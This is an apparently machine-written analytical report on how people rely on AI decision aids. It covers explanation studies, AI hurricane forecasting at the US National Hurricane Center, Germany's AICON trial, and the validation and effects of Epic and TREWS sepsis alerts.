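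Other kinds of explanation have produced a similar pattern. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted correct advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only pointed to features of the case. But people shown examples rejected wrong advice less often than people given no explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people believed long written explanations because they sounded plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic.

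In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, however, people overrode it in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will increase the overall rate of appropriate reliance.

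*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of concept bottleneck models with a total of 705 lay participants. In the first, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, they sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person saw eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong. Participants either had no help, saw only the model's answer, saw the answer and six concepts such as "striped chest", or saw both and could change the concepts.

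For emails, every form of help from the model raised accuracy, from 76 per cent to between 81 and 83 per cent, and showing the concepts made no significant difference to overall accuracy. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the model's answer. This is direct evidence that an explanation can reduce reliance on wrong answers, although the result only just reached statistical significance.

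The results for sparrows are different. Bogani and colleagues published the figures in the first two columns below. Most of the last column is calculated from them, and rounding could make those calculated values wrong by 4 or 5 points.

| Help with the sparrows | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Model's answer | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
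| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy when the model was right. But when it was wrong, people with help seem to have done worse than people without it, which is consistent with automation bias, and seeing the concepts did not prevent this. The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, so they are only suggestive, but they show no sign of the success found with the emails.

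Being able to change the concepts may have helped those who did so. About a third of the people given this option never used it. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86 per cent, significantly better than the 79 per cent for people shown only the model's answer, and raised its accuracy when the model was wrong from 60 to 65 per cent. People who experiment with a tool may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference for emails. The email task was more familiar and its concepts, such as "time pressure", were vaguer. But overall, people randomly given the option to change the concepts did no better than people who could only view them.

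On one question, whether the model could outperform a human novice, those who did use it also rated the model lower than people who saw only its answer. If the ratings were lower because people had seen the model's mistakes, the explanation did what a good one should, though a developer who hoped to increase trust would be disappointed. All the forecasters Cains and colleagues interviewed thought better of the storm classifier because of its interactive display, but they had not yet used it to make a decision.

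Making people think before they see the advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing, has a better record of improving reliance than most explanations. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that improved reliance, along with second opinions, and list the common feature-based and example-based explanations among those with no effect. A forecast office could try it by asking forecasters to write down their own probability before opening the hail tool. This would take perhaps a minute, which forecasters may not have during an outbreak. It would also give the office the initial estimates it needs to measure reliance.

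Testing an explanation properly would take many forecasters. Suppose an explanation raised resistance to wrong advice from 40 to 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 385 cases per group in which the forecaster was right and the tool wrong. If such cases made up 10 in every 100, as in the earlier example, each group would have to judge about 3,850 cases. At 40 past cases per forecaster, that means about 96 forecasters with the explanation and 96 without, whereas Cains and colleagues interviewed 16. Researchers can reduce the number by choosing more cases in which the tool fails. Schemmer and colleagues did this with an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, picking reviews so that it was right only half the time. But forecasters who noticed that the tool failed this often would have good reason to stop relying on it, with or without an explanation.

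## How AI models entered operational forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center, part of the National Weather Service, forecasts the position and strongest wind of each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific every six hours, up to five days ahead. Each year it publishes the errors of its own forecasts and of each piece of guidance on the same storms. Researchers who study reliance seldom have such a record. In 2025 the Center first used AI weather models in real time, and the best of them came from Google DeepMind.

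Google DeepMind released the model in June 2025. It produced 50 forecasts at a time, up to 15 days ahead, and shares its basic design with FGN. It learned from ERA5, which understates the strength of cyclones, and from the records of nearly 5,000 past storms (Google DeepMind, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). It forecasts a storm's strongest wind as a separate quantity, so it doesn't have to reproduce the storm's core on a grid with points 28 km apart.

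### From first tests to the official forecast

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, then the Center's science officer, says the Center and its partners tested AI tools before anyone used them for decisions. An experimental version of the forecasters' workstation software showed the DeepMind ensemble next to NOAA's AIGEFS. As forecasters gained experience during the season, they began to use the new models as guidance, so the phases that Cains and colleagues describe overlapped.

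A fair verification has to use forecasts that would have been available in time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an official forecast that starts from conditions at 12:00 UTC and is issued at 15:00. The 12:00 GFS run is not ready until about 16:00, so the Center takes the 06:00 run and shifts it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position at 12:00. If the 06:00 run placed the storm 20 km too far north at 12:00, the shifted track starts 20 km farther south. The Center calculates its models' errors from these shifted forecasts.

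Forecasters also look at a consensus, which combines several models. Suppose five models each have a typical error of 100 km in a storm's east–west position, with no shared bias. If the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{1+4\rho}{5}}\ \text{km}$$

This gives 45 km if the errors are unrelated and 77 km if their correlation is 0.5. An AI model can therefore improve a consensus without being more accurate than the other models, as long as its errors differ from theirs. One of the Center's aids, HCCA, weights models by their past performance and corrects their usual biases rather than simply averaging their forecasts.

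The forecaster then decides, and may rely on the guidance more for one quantity than for another. In August 2026, the National Hurricane Center's track forecast for a storm called Iselle was very close to both HCCA and the DeepMind average. But for the first 36 hours, the forecaster put the storm's winds near the top of the models' range, after noting that it had become better organized.

### Track and intensity errors in 2025

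The table gives average errors for the Atlantic. "DeepMind" is the mean of the model's ensemble.

| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Track error (km)** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
| DeepMind | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
| HCCA consensus | 58 | 97 | 162 | 219 | 301 |
| GFS | 85 | 146 | 238 | 410 | 671 |
| **Intensity error (knots)** | | | | | |
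| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| HCCA consensus | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| GFS | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |

DeepMind's three-day track error was 18 per cent smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of the GFS. Storms are easier to forecast in some years than in others, so the Center also compares errors with those of a simple formula based only on how past storms behaved and the current storm's recent motion. At three days, DeepMind's error was 77 per cent smaller than the formula's, compared with 72 per cent for the official forecast and 56 per cent for the GFS. At five days, the consensus, rather than DeepMind, had the smallest error.

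DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. In *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), Michael Lowry, the hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, reported that DeepMind had beaten the official intensity forecast at most ranges. But the Center's table shows smaller errors for DeepMind at only three of the eight ranges it covers, and a tie at one.

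In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model had a five-day track error of 162 km, against 207 km for the official forecasts and 295 km for the GFS, but its intensity errors were larger than the official ones at every range. A forecaster who had learned in the Atlantic to distrust the model's track after four days would have been wrong to distrust it in the eastern Pacific too.

Results from the live 2025 season partly supported the developer's claims. Google DeepMind says the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In the Atlantic, its track error at three days (123 km) roughly matched that of ECMWF's physics-based model at two days (121 km). *DeepMind AI Cyclone Model Enters National Hurricane Center's Operational Workflow* (Particle.news, 2025) reports that in tests before the launch, the model's five-day tracks were 140 km closer to the storms' actual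 positions than those of ECMWF's ensemble. In the 2025 season, its five-day tracks were 90 km closer than those of ECMWF's single forecast in the Pacific but only 3 km closer in the Atlantic.

The forecasters were consulting DeepMind's model, so these comparisons cannot show how good their forecasts would have been without it. The comparisons also leave out the first two Atlantic and first five Pacific storms, for which the model was not available. A referee for *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, 2026), the research paper on the model, pointed out that if researchers score only the cases in which every model forecast a cyclone, a conservative model that misses many storms can score very well. The referee asked for each system's hit rate as well. The referee had also independently tested the model's live forecasts and found its intensity probabilities better than those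 of existing models.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm on 21 October 2025 and struck Jamaica a week later with winds of 160 knots, tying the Atlantic landfall record. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives a preliminary count of 93 deaths, 45 of them in Jamaica. The steering winds were weak, and model forecasts differed widely. The GFS predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica.

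Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that five days before landfall, the company's ensemble gave an 80 per cent chance that Melissa would hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. Two days later the figure was close to 100 per cent. When Melissa's winds were still 40 knots, the Center's five-day forecast put the storm over western Jamaica at 125 knots, a Category 4. The Center forecast a Category 5 landfall nearly three days ahead, and its position forecast from four days before landfall was off by about 20 km.

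Reinhart judges that, over the storm's life, DeepMind's track forecasts were comparable to the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of any other individual model. The forecasters had smaller intensity errors than any of their guidance out to four days. One possible reason is that the comparison uses the ensemble's mean. If 40 members forecast 145 knots and the other 10 forecast 70, the mean is 130 knots, a Category 4 storm, even though 80% of the members forecast Category 5. A forecaster who looks at all the members can choose the more likely outcome.

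It is hard to say how much of the official forecast's success was due to DeepMind. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) credits both improved regional hurricane models and AI ensembles with giving forecasters the confidence to predict faster strengthening. Nobody recorded what the forecasters would have predicted with the regional models alone.

It is also unclear whether forecasters should have forecast Category 5 two days sooner. The model was in its first season, and one storm cannot show whether its 80 per cent forecasts come true 80 per cent of the time. A Category 4 forecast already justified major preparations in Jamaica, so the delay probably did less harm than wrongly forecasting no hurricane would have. Hogsett prefers not to judge a model by one storm, and points out that physics-based models did better on others.

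### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

DeepMind's track forecasts did even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for all storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the best.

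Average error doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its predicted track swung back and forth between runs while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the forecasters had settled on the right track sooner. Officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again every six hours, so a steadier but slightly less accurate forecast may serve them better. The Center knowingly accepts some loss of accuracy for this reason.

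Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026. Many physics-based models forecast a track towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind forecast one to the Florida Panhandle. On the morning of 7 October the Center moved its track east, though not as far as DeepMind or HCCA, and issued coastal watches. That night the Center continued to give those two aids more weight, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October with winds of about 91 knots (105 mph).

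Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports a preliminary comparison of the ensembles by the weather technology company HurriLab. More than three days ahead, DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The ECMWF and NOAA physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Both centres' AI ensembles came between DeepMind's and the physics-based ones.

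The results for intensity were again different from those for track. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Center's director, Michael Brennan, said the Center's blended forecast had predicted the strength of Isaias better than DeepMind had. An emergency manager who had adopted DeepMind's whole forecast because its track forecast was excellent would have had a worse estimate of the wind.

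### Right for unknown reasons

Meteorologists are not entirely comfortable with this success. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists like to know why a model is right, and that he does not know why this one is. Lowry added that they also do not know why the model is wrong when it is wrong. Google DeepMind cannot fully explain the model's performance either. Meteorologists had long thought that intensity forecasts needed a very fine grid, yet a smaller version of the model does well with grid points 111 km apart. The company calls the reason an open research question.

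ECMWF's AIFS forecast cyclone tracks well in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity, which Local 10 attributes largely to training. AIFS was trained on coarse data in which cyclones are too weak, whereas DeepMind's model was also trained on records of their actual winds. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction that cut AIFS's intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. ECMWF has so far applied it only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble.

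This explains why the model can forecast strong winds, but not why it forecasts them for one storm rather than another. A forecaster can partly check the predicted track, since the model also predicts the surrounding winds that steer the storm. Intensity is harder to check. Another referee pointed out that the cyclone properties the model predicts do not feed back into its atmosphere, so its weather map may not show a storm that matches the forecast wind.

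The unease would be a poor reason to ignore the model. Forecasters know the equations in the GFS, but its forecast of Melissa was still poor. Understanding why a model works would, however, help them judge whether it will work in a storm unlike those of 2025 and 2026, which they cannot determine from its record alone.

### What two seasons warrant

Two seasons contain so few storms that a single one can change the averages. Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30 per cent at four to seven days. The 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts in the 2025 comparison came from at most 11 storms, and errors in forecasts for the same storm tend to be correlated. In 2026 the Atlantic had ten named storms, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and only Isaias became a hurricane. The Pacific was much busier, so the evidence on track forecasts there is stronger.

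The record also covers more than one model. In September 2025, Google changed the software that locates storms in the output, and in October it put a new version, WeatherNext 2, into operation. In 2026 it raised the number of ensemble members from 50 to as many as 1,000, and by September of that year it was showing an experimental ensemble from WeatherNext 3. Physics-based models usually change at most once a year.

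A model's past performance can still be a useful guide after an update. *WeatherNext 3* describes the 2025 hurricane model and WeatherNext 2 as extremely similar in performance, and all the current versions scored about the same in HurriLab's analysis of Isaias. But average errors can hide a change, as they do in the update to WeatherNext 3. Its track and intensity errors are slightly smaller than its predecessor's, but its ensemble members differ too little in intensity and wind-field size. A forecaster who had learned to trust the old version's 80 per cent probabilities would have to check how often events given that probability occur under the new version. Developers can rerun a new version on past storms, but only storms that played no part in its training give a fair test.

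Dependence on a private developer is another concern. The Center's staff give Google regular feedback, but Google decides when the model changes. In August 2026 Google released the code and weights of the 2025 model and WeatherNext 2, so others can run and examine them. The model still depends on a public service, ECMWF, for the analysis that starts each forecast. Forecasts from some AI models also failed to arrive on time in 2025.

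Some of the model's evaluators are not independent of it either. Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and Hogsett co-authored Google DeepMind's research paper, and Hogsett now runs HurriLab. Their involvement matters less than it would for a questionnaire, because a track error is a distance between two points on a map, but it is still a reason to want evaluations from people who had no part in the work.

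Consensus protects forecasters against the failure of one model. If four models agree and a fifth is 500 km too far east, a simple average moves only 100 km. But averaging also dilutes the forecast of a model that is right when the others are wrong. In Isaias, a simple average of mostly physics-based models would have stayed too far west. Weighting models by past performance helps, but the weights for a newly updated model reflect its predecessor's performance. Consensus also doesn't protect against errors that the models share. DeepMind, AIFS and the IFS all start from ECMWF's analysis, so if the analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, all three forecasts could be wrong.

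The record justifies giving DeepMind's track forecasts a great deal of weight, especially up to three days ahead. It gives no comparable reason to prefer the model's intensity forecasts to the Center's, or to drop the physics-based models.

### AICON's trial in Germany

The German weather service took longer over its own global AI model, AICON. Göcke and colleagues report that it began technical operation in September 2025, about six months before it became fully operational. During those months, the service's forecasting department checked it extensively as part of the daily forecast routine. Because forecasters could test it on each day's weather, they could gather evidence far faster than the Center can from hurricanes.

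Forecasters could also compare AICON with a familiar model, the service's own physics-based ICON. AICON learned from data produced with ICON and uses a grid derived from ICON's. Forecasters and developers work for the same organization, which decides when to update AICON. During development, the team tried training AICON on forecasts of up to 24 hours, as many other developers do to improve scores. This smoothed away small features, so the team went back to training on single three-hour steps.

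AICON was competitive with ICON when checked against observations, particularly for weather near the ground in the short to medium range. This is a sound basis for everyday use. But the trial ran from September to the beginning of March, so it missed most of the season for severe hail and extreme heat. Forecasters then had to forecast both with a model they had known for only one autumn and winter.

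## A comparison from medicine: early warning of sepsis

Hundreds of American hospitals use AI warnings of sepsis. Staff who rely on these warnings often cannot check them afterward the way a forecaster can check yesterday's AICON forecast against the observed weather.

### What a sepsis model predicts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to a severe infection damages its own organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis. Giving fluids and antibiotics early saves lives, but sepsis is often hard to recognize while it is developing.

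Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, makes the most widely used early-warning model for sepsis in the United States. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, based on data such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results, pulse, blood pressure, nurses' assessments and medication. A score above a threshold that the hospital chooses sets off an alert. The score is not a probability, so 60 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of sepsis. It also does not refer to a fixed period ahead. In recent tests the typical alert came two to ten hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

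Those criteria are themselves a problem, because researchers have to infer from records who had sepsis and when it began. The most common research definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs that a doctor suspected infection (an order for a culture, together with antibiotics) and a marked worsening of organ function at around the same time. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, about two and a half times the 2,366 under the definition used for federal quality reporting. Meteorologists also disagree about hail reports, but usually by less. The model's area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

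### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model set off alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 843 of those patients had sepsis. In the terms used for hail warnings, its hit rate was 33 per cent and its false alarm ratio was 88 per cent.

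Doctors had already acted for many of the 843 patients. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis.

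Its inputs had a similar fault because they included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of the doctor's own suspicion. A hail tool that used the office's own warnings as an input would likewise score well without giving the forecaster any new information. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the Epic model's area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

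### Version 2 at different hospitals

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each health system can tune using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

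| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Yet in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the original, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

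The last row of the table matters because the test left out patients who developed sepsis before their scores were considered usable. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. With the excluded patients counted, the Michigan threshold gave a usable warning in at most about 42 per cent of cases.

Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the areas fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall for Sepsis-3 when they cut off the scores at the culture or antibiotic order, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the order for lactate, a blood test doctors often order because they are worried about sepsis. That fall is too large to ignore, though part of it may come from a change in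 which patients remained in the comparison.

Each hospital has to validate the model for itself, because a threshold that works at one may not work at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, since it needed a threshold of 14 to catch that many. Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's threshold. The model also tends to do worse where patients are sicker. In Dutta and colleagues' study, its area under the curve for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a study of the first version at nine hospitals also found worse results where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

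Weather models also vary in skill from place to place, as AIFS does between the tropics and elsewhere, but air obeys the same physics everywhere. Hospitals differ in which tests they order, how soon they order them, and how they record them. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) found differences in patients, inputs and outcome definitions when they tried to use an American score in a Dutch hospital.

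Local validation is also hard for small hospitals. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases in a year and the model catches 12, the true hit rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive too many false or unhelpful alerts start to dismiss alerts without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. It resembles the cry-wolf effect, but a nurse can get more alerts in a week than a household gets tornado warnings in a decade. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to both workload and the model's errors.

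The apparent burden of false alerts depends on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an untuned version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The usual way uses only the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

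They then asked, for every hour of each stay, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method doesn't count an alert as false if it came more than eight hours before the patient developed sepsis. Its result also looks better because most patients without sepsis have short stays, which leave little time to set off an alert. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences and to how meteorologists verify forecasts.

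Tuttle and colleagues' result is less favorable than others. Wong and colleagues tested tuned models and found areas of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored every prediction over the next 12 hours. Tuning probably explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the area separately for each hour after admission, so the model's score did not benefit from most sepsis beginning soon after arrival. But both studies found a heavy alert burden. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

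Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. An early false alarm could mute a later alert that would have been correct.

### When an alert changes the outcome

A sepsis alert can change both the patient's illness and the record of it, whereas a hail warning has no effect on whether hail falls. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. Staff respond quickly and prevent it in 10 of them, so those 10 correct alerts look like false alarms. The alerts also lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for patients without sepsis. If 10 of those patients have failing organs for some other reason, they meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and 10 false alarms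 look correct. The record shows 30 sepsis cases, as many as there would have been without the alerts, but 10 of those patients did not have sepsis.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They are partly reassured because sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The unchanged rate is less reassuring than it seems, since the two errors in the example also leave the rate unchanged. Their definition of sepsis also leaves out patients whom nobody treated. If the model correctly flagged such a patient and the staff ignored the alert, it would count as a false alarm.

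One solution is to run a model without showing staff its scores, as Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues did. This keeps the alerts from changing the outcome, but it can't show whether they would help anyone. To find that out, researchers have to switch the alerts on and compare patients' outcomes with and without them.

### TREWS

The best-known study of this kind, by Adams and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2022), examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the system with nurses and intensive-care doctors. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), it monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality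 was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19 per cent) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also had less organ failure and shorter hospital stays.

All of these patients had an alert, but they were not randomly assigned to a quick or a slow response. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients who would have done better anyway. Suppose 600 patients have an obvious infection and a 10 per cent risk of death, while 400 have a confusing illness and a 20 per cent risk. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 80 per cent of the obvious cases but only 40 per cent of the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation has no effect on survival, 12.5 per cent of the promptly confirmed patients die, compared with 16.7 per cent of the rest, a relative difference of 25 per cent.

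Adams and colleagues' adjustment would remove such a difference if the records showed which cases were confusing. It could not correct for something a doctor saw at the bedside but did not write down, or for a ward that was short of staff that night and slow at everything. The bias could also run the other way, if clinicians responded fastest to the patients closest to death.

The result is often presented as cause and effect. Bayesian Health, which now develops the system, wrote in May 2026 that sepsis patients are 18 per cent less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. The company was announcing the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance of its sepsis monitor, the first for a continuous AI monitor of this kind. It also reports a clinician engagement rate of 89 per cent, far above the 13 per cent for Epic's alerts at one health system, although the two figures may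 not measure the same thing. High engagement is good evidence that staff found the alerts worth opening, but it doesn't show whether the alerts saved lives.

One fairer comparison that doesn't need randomization is between patients who score just above an alert threshold and those who score just below it. These patients are much alike, so a sudden difference in their care at the threshold probably comes from the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that used this method for an alert about general deterioration. At the threshold, the alert and the staff meeting it triggered were associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed their care escalated. The method provides little evidence about the alert's effect on patients far above the threshold,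 who are usually the sickest.

### Randomized trials

Few researchers have measured how sepsis alerts affect patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had examined clinical outcomes in practice. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, combined seven randomized trials of any type of sepsis alert, with 3,409 patients in total. The odds of death were 16 per cent lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 40 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Patients also received antibiotics about five minutes sooner with alerts, but neither difference was statistically significant.

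A much larger trial appeared after their search ended. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced alerts on 45 Saudi Arabian wards in random order and compared wards that had alerts with wards still waiting for them. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 per cent lower with alerts. Sensible Medicine criticises the paper for stressing the relative reduction over the absolute one and for counting only deaths in hospital. The alert used a simple rule based on a few bedside signs, with no machine learning, so the trial is stronger evidence for screening than for AI.

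Trials of machine-learning alerts have had mixed results. In a Thai hospital, 68.4 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alerts and 60.1 per cent without, though the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes. A trial by Scott and colleagues also introduced alerts in random order, and about 39 per cent of patients received early treatment whether or not staff could see the alerts.

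Faster or more complete treatment does not guarantee better outcomes. In a 2026 trial, emergency doctors received feedback from a language model on their sepsis care, and compliance with the federal treatment standard rose from 70.1 to 82.9 per cent. Clinical Trials Arena reports no significant effect on intensive-care admissions or deaths, but with 301 patients the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

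### Learning whom to trust

The Kansas forecaster learns from public reports within a day whether hail fell, so after a season she has some basis for deciding when to follow her tool. A nurse whose patient recovers after an alert and a course of antibiotics cannot tell whether the antibiotics cured sepsis or the patient never had it. Even after a long career with the model, she may not know which alerts to believe. Her trust has to rest much more on other people's studies, which may come from hospitals unlike hers.

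The difference is one of degree, since hail can also fall on empty ranchland without anyone reporting it. But the forecast is not usually the reason a hail report is missing.

Hit rates, false alarm ratios and ROC curves apply to sepsis warnings with little change, provided that researchers state how they define sepsis and whether staff could see the alerts. Researchers can measure calibration only after a hospital has converted the scores into probabilities. Lead time is less reliable for sepsis than for storms, because a storm has an observable start, while the recorded start of sepsis may be the minute a doctor ordered a test.

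At the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms in Dutta and colleagues' study, 11.4 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Under the cost-loss rule, responding to every alert is therefore worthwhile only if the burden of responding is less than 11.4 per cent of the harm the response prevents in a patient with sepsis. A quick check by a nurse would probably pass this test, but giving every flagged patient strong antibiotics might not. This fits the study's finding that the model was beneficial only where a false alarm does little harm.

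Measures of appropriate reliance are the hardest to transfer. They require knowing whether the advice was right, which may be impossible to find out once staff have acted on a sepsis alert. Hospitals can still count how often staff open, confirm or dismiss alerts, but a high dismissal rate could mean either good judgement or alert fatigue.

Weather services could borrow the staggered trial from medicine. A service that plans to give a new hail tool to all its offices could introduce it to them in random order and compare the warnings of offices that have it with those of offices still waiting. The comparison would show what the tool adds to the forecasters' work, and the warnings would not affect where hail falls.
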